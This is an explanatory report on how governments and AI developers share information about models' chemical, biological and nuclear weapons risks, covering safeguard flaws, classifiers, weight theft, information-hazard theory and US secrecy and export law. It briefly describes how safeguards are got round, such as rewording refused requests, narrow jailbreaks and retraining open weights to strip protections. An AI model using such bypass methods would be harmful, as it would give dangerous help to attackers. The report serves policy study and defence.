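# Sharing AI security information between governments and developers when weapons of mass destruction are involved

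## What information is at stake and who holds it

For weapons of mass destruction, AI security information is knowledge about whether and how an AI model could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Governments and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of it. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them. Governments know how the weapons work and who is trying to get them. Much of the governments' knowledge is classified, which means the law restricts it to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Since about 2024, governments and developers have exchanged some of what they know, mostly under voluntary agreements.

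Much of the reason for doing so comes from biology. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a person or a model solves practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) report in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo outperformed 43 percent of expert virologists on the test in 2023, and the company's o3 outperformed 94 percent in 2025. Most virologists in a survey had expected no model to beat a top team before 2030. Developers have since replaced both models with stronger ones.

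Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that a high score on the test shows knowledge, not the ability to turn it into a weapon. The point from Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is about what specialists call uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools they already have. Estimating uplift requires knowing what has stopped people from building these weapons so far, which AI companies mostly do not know.

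### Why neither side can judge the risk alone

Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and a US defense research agency paid for the early internet. But private companies built modern AI, and they own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States. Officials responsible for protecting the public therefore depend on companies for the most basic facts about the technology, and may not even know that a model exists. Rosen and Covino note in *After Mythos* that companies typically use their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them, and that testing of these internal models is voluntary and uneven.

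The gap in developers' own knowledge is clearest in the nuclear case. A model's fluent answer to a question about weapons physics may repeat a textbook, be wrong, or come close to a real secret, and a developer's staff cannot tell which without access to the secret. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives the sensitivity of such information as the reason the company sought a government partner in 2024. It partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against their spread. NNSA still had to keep its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the two tested their joint work on invented conversations.

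Governments and developers run into trouble when they have no common set of facts. According to Hersman, the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models on June 12, 2026: Mythos 5 and its more heavily protected version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's protections but does not work generally. Access returned on June 30, after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

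That dispute grew out of concern over hacking, where cooperation ought to be easiest. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and officials can compare real cases, and they already have channels for doing so. Demonstrated cases of biological misuse are rare, and Hersman writes that government and industry have no ready-made mechanism for sharing information about them. This slightly overstates the gap, since a US government center already tests models for biological and chemical risks by agreement with developers. But those tests are unclassified, and there is a strong case for Hersman's main complaint, which is that no standing channel carries classified information in both directions.

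### The main bodies

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's director described it to Congress as an industry-supported non-profit (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). It runs a private channel through which its six members tell one another about dangers in their models.

The US government's main testing center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In 2026 President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects inside NASA. The center is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards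 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the abbreviation CAISI is still used.

The center's work has changed less than its name. Its tasks, listed on NIST's official page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The center is small for such a role. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

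The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body and CAISI's closest counterpart, with a budget about eight times as large as CAISI's.

NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories supply the nuclear expertise. Their role grew in October 2024, when President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

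US intelligence agencies collect secret information about foreign governments, terrorists and weapons programs. The most relevant here are the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, which has its own AI Security Center, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the rest. Rosen and Covino regard the director's office as the natural place to gather classified intelligence on threats, and CAISI as better placed to hear from companies and outside testers. If they are right, no single agency today has both kinds of information.

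### Five kinds of information

There is no official list of the information governments and developers might share with each other. The Forum's agreement among developers covers three categories: flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. These suit an exchange between companies but leave out what only governments know. The wider exchange between governments and developers covers five kinds of information.

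**Capability findings** are test results that show what a model can do in a dangerous field, whether or not anyone has misused it. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) produced through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark should help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A model's score on such a test is fairly harmless to share because it contains no chemical knowledge, but the questions and the model's answers can be more dangerous.

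**Safeguard flaws** are weaknesses in the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. One common safeguard is a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmless or dangerous so that the developer can block or review the dangerous ones. Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It raised no false alarms in tests on invented conversations, but when real users began discussing events in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations together correctly classified these as harmless. Flaws that let dangerous conversations through are far more sensitive than false alarms, because anyone who learns of a reliable way past a safeguard can use it.

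Developers find **signs of misuse** in their users' behavior. In one benign case, Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught deliberately alarming prompts from the company's own red team, staff who play the part of attackers and did not know the classifier was running. There are many real cases in hacking. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in their operations. With CBRN weapons, a developer will more often have an ambiguous trace, perhaps a run of odd questions from one account. The user could be a student, a novelist or someone dangerous. An intelligence agency might be able to tell which by comparing the trace with what it already knows. That is why Hersman wants companies to pass on suspicious patterns quickly, without ordinary users' identities.

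**Thefts and intrusions** matter most when they expose a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold everything the model has learned. Whoever copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and account bans. Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier developers remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to use the Forum to warn one another about distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. The companies have a commercial motive, but they also have a security reason because, as Meserole explained, distillation carries over a model's capabilities without the safeguards.

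**Government threat intelligence** covers both the weapons and the people who want them. For example, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it and build their classifier from it. Intelligence about who is seeking weapons is harder to share because it can expose the spies or intercepted messages it came from. Agencies have more freedom to share intelligence on cyber threats. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that they can already share it with AI companies.

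Developers hold most of the first-hand evidence about models, and governments hold most of the evidence about weapons and adversaries. But CAISI and UK AISI produce their own capability findings, and an intelligence agency may learn of a theft before the victim does.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Information can move in more than one way, and people often use the terms for these ways loosely. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum tried to define the terms in an issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. In the brief, an incident is an event that has happened, such as attempted misuse, a failed safeguard or a theft of weights. The brief compares three activities on four points.

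| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | Immediately, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing the damage |
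| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the people affected |

A developer that discovers a new kind of jailbreak in routine testing and describes it to other developers, so that they can check their own models, is engaged in information sharing. If someone uses the jailbreak a month later to get dangerous help from the model, incident response includes closing the account and repairing the filter, perhaps with help from outside experts. Incident reporting is the formal notice that the developer must send to a legally designated authority if the event meets criteria set by law. A company may also report by choice, but the Forum treats legal obligation as the normal case.

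Near-misses and odd signals often fall below the threshold for a formal report, and the Forum argues that voluntary channels suit them better. It warns that companies will say less in these channels if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that vague definitions can overwhelm an authority with trivial reports, and that an authority may lack the staff to act on the reports it receives. The Forum has an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow, since its members are among the companies bound by them, but its argument about trivial reports is sound.

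Under the same definitions, a capability finding is not an incident. If a developer learns from a routine test that its model could give real help with a biological weapon, nobody has yet misused the model and no safeguard has failed. A reporting duty that begins only with an incident would therefore leave the authorities uninformed when a warning would be most useful. They would have to rely on the developer's willingness to share, or on a separate law that covers test results. The Frontier Model Forum cannot fill that gap by itself. Its slides from a government workshop two days after the brief, which have the same title as the brief, state that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

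### What secrecy protects and what it hides

In all of these exchanges, secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but it also keeps news of failures from the people who could fix them, from other developers whose models may have the same weakness, and from voters, who have to decide how much risk to accept. Specialists call true information that is dangerous to spread an information hazard. Because of such hazards, full openness is not a serious option for CBRN weapons, but full secrecy also harms people, in ways that are harder to see.

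Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for hazardous material. Egan and colleagues describe 2025 research in which Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous toxins so that the software missed them. Publishing the full details early would have shown attackers the gap, while saying nothing would have left the DNA companies relying on faulty software. Microsoft worked with industry and government on repairs, some of which were still incomplete in November 2025.

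The public's lack of information became a more pressing problem in 2026. Meserole told Congress that the hacking abilities of the newest models followed a trend visible for years and should not have surprised anyone, but that few policymakers had been aware of it. Over the summer CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. ABC News reported that by November the center's officials had been told to answer informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the government might soften or withhold findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. There may be good security reasons to withhold a particular report, but outsiders can't tell whether officials are holding it back because it contains dangerous detail or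 because it would embarrass a company.

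## When disclosure helps attackers and when it helps defenders

The effect of publishing a fact depends on who can use it and whether anyone can fix the weakness it reveals. This is why soldiers, who are taught to keep information secret, and programmers, who are taught not to rely on secrecy for security, can both be right about their own work. The theory of when to withhold information comes from philosophy, law and biosecurity, and most of it is older than today's AI models.

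### How true information causes harm

The term information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom catalogs these harms but deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to withhold it.

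A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without such details. An engineer who hears that a fission reaction can power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and rivals who see a successful demonstration learn that the effort is worth making. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has many options, and a warning that singles out the most effective ones saves that person a long search.

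Tests of AI models can create the same hazards. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked test results could steer malicious people toward research they would otherwise have thought unpromising. Even a score with no technical content could create this attention hazard. Detailed test methods are closer to a data hazard, because they can include the techniques testers use to draw dangerous abilities out of a model.

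Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, applied Bostrom's idea of information hazards to biology. They argue that biosecurity still concentrates on materials, such as stocks of a dangerous virus, when information is increasingly the greater concern. They also argue that the danger of a finding depends partly on who might misuse it, and so reject the usual picture of a single scale from open to secret. If the likely attackers are a few skilled state scientists and the finding is easy to make, they probably know it already, so publishing it adds little risk and helps defenders. Publishing the same finding is risky when the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them could never have made the discovery themselves.

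Lewis and colleagues suggest that information is more dangerous when it adds a lot to what is widely available, and most dangerous when it supplies the hardest missing piece, which may be a practical technique that scientists rarely write down. A finding can also become more dangerous over time, as the equipment needed to use it gets cheaper. When nobody knows how large the hazard is, they recommend caution, because underestimating it would do more harm than overestimating it. This advice is easy to overuse, because almost every new finding is uncertain, and withholding it can stop other scientists from resolving the uncertainty.

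### Who learns from a disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton administration, tried to explain why soldiers and programmers disagree about disclosure. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asked how much a disclosure helps attackers by telling them about a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. The answers produce four cases.

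| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell defenders, keep it from attackers |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Military and intelligence: keep it secret |

An army that published a map of its own minefield would help the enemy and learn little in return, and its own soldiers can get the map through the chain of command. Software companies, by contrast, have huge numbers of users, no way to reach only the honest ones, and often no power to make anyone install a repair. Swire concluded that disclosure does more for defenders under those conditions. Information sharing is the hard case because disclosure would help both sides a lot, as with the gap that Microsoft found in DNA-screening software.

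How long secrecy protects a defense also depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a homeowner who hides a pit under leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the trespasser's friends soon learn to walk around it. Hackers can attack firewalls, encryption and mass-market software repeatedly with little effort, so they discover the traps hidden there. An intruder can, however, pass a concealed camera many times without learning that it is there. AI safeguards include both kinds of defense. A user can see a refusal, reword the request and try again, whereas a classifier that silently flags conversations gives the user much less to learn from.

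According to Swire, open publication works only if it gives attackers little information, improves the design of defenses and spreads those defenses to other people. If any of these conditions fails, secrecy is more valuable than open source advocates have acknowledged. With weapons of mass destruction, publication often fails to spread defenses to others.

### Whether anyone can fix the weakness

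In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed access to the real ones to prepare. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied that these arguments rest on features of software that other fields may lack.

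Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could use it if they had it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who benefits also depends on the form of the disclosure. A new scientific insight mainly helps strong teams, ready-made code helps weaker ones, and trained model weights help people who cannot afford the training.

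How much disclosure helps defenders depends largely on whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it. Programmers can often write a patch that completely removes a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Locksmiths accused the researcher, who came from computer security, of acting irresponsibly. Some biological viruses are even harder to defend against, because decades of work may not produce a vaccine, as with HIV.

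Shevlane and Dafoe argued that weaknesses exploited by AI misuse are often harder to fix than software flaws, much like weaknesses in physical locks. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. This worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit no patch can change. Automatic detection helps less than it seems to, since attackers can train their systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

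They were writing mainly about fake text and speech and counted only effects on security. Scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories may still justify publishing something that harms security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds the parallels with computer security informative, including those on community input and public trust. These views may be compatible, because outside scrutiny can improve a system even when publishing one flaw in it would be a mistake.

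### Four kinds of finding

Researchers who find a cyber vulnerability usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. Many attackers can find flaws by themselves, and once users install a patch, the published knowledge is nearly useless against them. Delaying publication is worthwhile because attacks start sooner and spread further after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

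AI models complicate this rule. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard for every user at once, much as the owner of a website can. This isn't possible once the weights are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall released weights and that users can bypass the safeguards, for example by training the model further. Once a developer has fixed its own service, describing a jailbreak might therefore be safe for that service, but the same jailbreak might still work on other companies' open models.

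For **nuclear** weapon designs, the case for secrecy is stronger than the case for disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine that scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. The research would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but hardly helped them protect their own, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a bunker. Defenders need only basic facts, such as the size of the explosion and the threat from fallout. Secrecy matters mainly against large, state-like organizations, since Lewis and colleagues judge that only they could build a nuclear weapon even with perfect knowledge.

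The case for secrecy is weaker for findings about nuclear power plants. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes a series of reports by Congress's audit office on weak defenses at commercial plants. The reports could have helped terrorists choose a target, but they also played a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Publication was useful because the plants' owners could fix the problem but had been reluctant to.

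Shevlane and Dafoe do not discuss **chemical** weapons, so this paragraph relies more on inference. A chemical agent does not multiply or pass from one victim to the next, so an attacker has to make and deliver enough of it to do the intended harm. Lewis and colleagues note that past weapons programs had such trouble distributing toxins, the poisons that living things produce, that even a state could not count on mass casualties. Know-how that makes production or delivery easier is therefore especially sensitive, and most defenders do not need it in full. By contrast, suppliers and customs officers can act on a warning that attackers may seek a certain ingredient, and officials can give them that warning privately. Many chemical findings probably belong in Swire's information-sharing case.

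Biological findings vary most in whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders. Publication may save more lives than it endangers if scientists can develop a treatment within a reasonable time. Otherwise, it may mainly help attackers, who need only one agent that spreads. Lewis and colleagues also count nature among the "bad actors", because a flu virus can evolve toward a pandemic by itself, and keeping research secret makes that evolution harder to watch for.

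A single disclosure rule would therefore work badly in at least one of the four fields. Software researchers often publish flaws after about a month. Doing the same in nuclear physics would give away weapon designs against which there is no good defense. Permanent secrecy suits those designs, but it would leave software flaws unrepaired and flu laboratories unaware of which changes in the virus to look for.

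### The H5N1 dispute

In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals in the laboratory. H5N1 rarely passes between people but has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

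The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee that advises the US government. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details, as reported in CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. NIH (2012) explained that the details could let people who wished to do harm repeat the experiments. Selected scientists would still receive the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to contain the data hazard and accepted the idea hazard, since the published conclusions would still reveal that such a virus was possible.

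The plan did not last. Flu researchers paused this type of work while officials from the United States, the Netherlands and the World Health Organization discussed what to do, and both scientists revised their papers. When the board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, its members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision.

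The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) lists what had changed since December: clearer information in the papers, advice from flu experts, unpublished data on the disease and relevant security information. Kawaoka's paper may also have been easier to approve because its virus spread between ferrets without killing any, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports. Publishing the findings could also help health officials, who would know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry.

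Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the wider policy questions, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. The Dutch government had meanwhile tried to use export law to control the work. On April 20, NIH's director and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice, The Scientist reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

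The board had better information the second time, so its reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong. But the first plan needed a trustworthy way to share the details with only some scientists. When the board changed its mind, it stressed an urgent need for better ways to communicate such research, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012). This suggests that no adequate process existed.

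*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) later described the biosecurity community's debate over such experiments as a model for AI researchers. The debate deserves that praise for its openness, since participants gave their reasons in public, but it started too late, after the experiments were over and Fouchier had announced the result. Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating hazards before the work starts, when scientists can still change an experiment or agree on who will see the results.

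### What secrecy costs

If scientists hide a dangerous result, other scientists may reproduce it by accident. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported in a published paper that their modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone would try the same with smallpox, a related virus. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could create. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues still think the possible catastrophe was large enough that publishing needed a strong justification.

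Secrecy can also leave defenders uninformed and mistakes uncorrected. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, and the journal agreed because no treatment was known. As a result, few laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

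Institutions also have their own reasons to keep too much secret. Swire argued that government agencies face no market test and so tend to hide more about computer security than is good for society, and that companies with monopoly power do the same. When Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland security officials in government and industry, 67 percent said the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had grown since 2000, and only five said it had shrunk. There were more than a hundred categories of such labels, and they made it harder for officials to share information even with one another.

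### Findings that are already public

People who want to repeat a dangerous finding often argue that this gives attackers nothing new because the finding is already on the internet. This is partly true. Lewis and colleagues measure a hazard by what it adds to widely available knowledge, and Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publication matters less if attackers would have learned the facts anyway.

Publicly available information can still go unnoticed, and attention alone can change what people attempt. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of groups that needed no leaked technical details to start pursuing biological weapons. When Western powers renounced these weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that they must be useful and began its own program. Al-Qaeda started work on bioterrorism after noticing how much Americans worried about it.

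Combining public facts can also produce new information. In 2003, Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public information to map the fiber-optic network of the United States and identify its critical choke points. Shapiro and Siegel note that the map would have interested terrorists, but that it also showed companies where they depended dangerously on one another. Similarly, the mutations in Fouchier's virus all existed in natural flu strains, though no single strain had all of them.

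Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with researchers who justify publishing a result by saying that another team will soon publish it. They point out that every team could say this, and recommend asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

The argument from availability is therefore sound mainly when the finding is already prominent, or when the only plausible attackers are skilled enough to have found it. But even when an obscure finding could help amateur attackers, trying to remove it from public view can make matters worse by drawing attention to it. Bostrom recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book about British intelligence, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Someone who comes across a dangerous detail in an old paper will often do best to tell the people who can act on it and otherwise leave the paper alone.

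## Laws that forbid sharing and laws that protect it

Even a developer that plans to share a dangerous finding only with people who can act on it has to check whether the law allows it. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act, export controls, and the rules on classified information can each forbid it. Other laws protect companies that share information, but Congress and federal agencies wrote most of them with hacking in mind.

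### Nuclear information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers a category of secrets called Restricted Data. The Energy Department's rules, in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, define it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

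Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information, and how the government classified his work.

The department's rules narrow the doctrine. They presume that detailed weapon designs are secret, but that basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most civilian reactor technology are open. Officials may not classify new information to hide an embarrassing mistake, or if there is significant doubt that it needs to be classified. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. Yet the same rules presume that new information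 fitting the definition is secret until an official decides otherwise. These provisions are hard to reconcile, and a cautious company lawyer will assume that the information is already secret.

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to ten years in prison. If the person intends either result, the maximum is life. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* forbids government employees and contractors from knowingly giving such data to anyone unauthorized, even if they expect no harm. Because the ban covers contractors of any federal agency, it may well apply to AI developers that sell their models to the government.

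### The *Progressive* case

The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the freelance writer Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and had seen no classified documents. The government sued to stop publication, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued an injunction.

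In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) accepted that some of the information was already public. But he found that some concepts in the article were not, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to select and combine the relevant facts. The article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base, but it might still help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable designs and get the weapon sooner.

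The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren replied that those papers were historical and that a specific statute prohibited this disclosure. He also pointed to a "disparity of risk," because a later court could correct a wrong ruling against the magazine but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

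The case ended without a final ruling. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. After another newspaper published a second letter that gave the secret away, the government dropped its case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November. The encyclopedia treats Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but Zhang and Henderson are right that it does not bind other courts. The courts have therefore not settled whether the Constitution lets the government suppress nuclear information that a private person worked out from public sources.

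This matters for AI because language models are good at combining scattered public facts, as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson think a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact came from a public source. If anyone can extract such information from a model's published weights, the weights might be born secret. If the model instead runs on the developer's own servers behind filters, perhaps only its outputs would be born secret.

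They also suggest that a developer's public warnings about CBRN risks could help prosecutors show that it had "reason to believe" its model would do harm. That seems implausible for a developer that blocks dangerous answers and reports them to the government, but a company's lawyers may advise its staff to write less down.

The government would also face constitutional limits if it tried to extend this kind of secrecy to AI research in general. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms, though not its weights. In their view, classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. American courts rarely allow such bans.

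### Ordinary classification

Officials classify most government secrets under an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526, rather than under the Atomic Energy Act. Under the order, information is unclassified until an official decides it needs protection. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Classification under the order can also end on a set date, whereas Restricted Data never becomes public automatically.

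Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated the problem in 1979, when it urged the two sides in the *Progressive* case to settle out of court. As Warren recounted, the federation warned that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

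If a developer finds in its own testing that a model can help with a biological weapon, the finding is not classified, however dangerous it is. But if the developer runs the test for the government or uses classified intelligence to design it, the results may be classified, and the company could lose the freedom to discuss a weakness in its own product. Developers that want the government's help should therefore agree with it beforehand on which results they can share.

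### When a conversation is an export

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department controls technology that has both civilian and military uses, the State Department controls technical data about weapons, and the Energy Department has separate rules for nuclear technology. Under the Commerce rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. A conversation between two colleagues in a US office can therefore require a license if one of them is on a work visa.

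Sending the same information to an allied government counts as an ordinary export. UK AISI is a foreign agency under these rules, even though it works closely with CAISI. Some exceptions cover friendly governments, but they vary with the item and destination.

Whether these rules cover a test result depends on how much detail it contains. The Commerce rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A benchmark score would rarely meet that definition, but a transcript in which a model explains how to produce a listed pathogen might. Detailed results like this transcript are the most useful to other safety teams, but they are also the most likely to need a license.

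The Commerce rules generally exclude published unclassified information. This protects open science, but it also means that a developer can face more legal trouble for describing a hazardous finding privately to a trusted foreign expert than for posting it online. Shortly after the June 2026 export action against Anthropic's models, Hersman argued that many export restrictions are poorly suited to today's AI industry and that Congress may have to change them.

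### Why silence can be safer

Suppose a tester asks a model about nuclear weapons and gets a detailed answer that appears to describe a working component. The tester cannot tell whether the answer is right, and officials who know may not be allowed to say. Rules in the eCFR forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming that suspected secrets in the open literature are accurate, because the confirmation can do more damage than the original text. The same concern applies to a model's answer, since an official who confirmed it would be giving away a secret.

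The developer must then decide who else may see the transcript. Sending it to a rival company so the rival can check its own model might be an unlawful communication of Restricted Data. Showing it to a foreign engineer who could repair the filter might count as an export. Even an internal bug report can cause legal trouble if staff in several countries can open it.

Hersman concludes that a developer is often legally safer keeping quiet, because passing on a controlled finding can bring civil penalties or criminal charges. This argument is most convincing for disclosures to other companies, foreign staff and allied governments, and less so for a report to the US government. A developer that gives the transcript to the Energy Department in good faith has little reason to think anyone will use it against the United States, and giving it to American officials within the country is not an export.

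Reporting to the government has other risks. An agency might use the report to punish the company, someone might obtain it through a public records request, or a plaintiff might cite it in a lawsuit. Silence has legal risks too, since victims of an attack could sue a developer that knew of the danger and did nothing. But that attack may never happen, while reporting exposes the company to risk immediately.

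The law restricts the sharing of biological and chemical findings less than nuclear ones. The Atomic Energy Act does not apply to them, and a private test result is not classified. A developer can usually describe such a finding to American officials, or to American staff at another company, without an export license. The main obstacle to sharing within the United States is that companies do not know how others will use what they share.

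### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress dealt with similar fears about hacking in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law's name is often shortened to CISA 2015, which is easily confused with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

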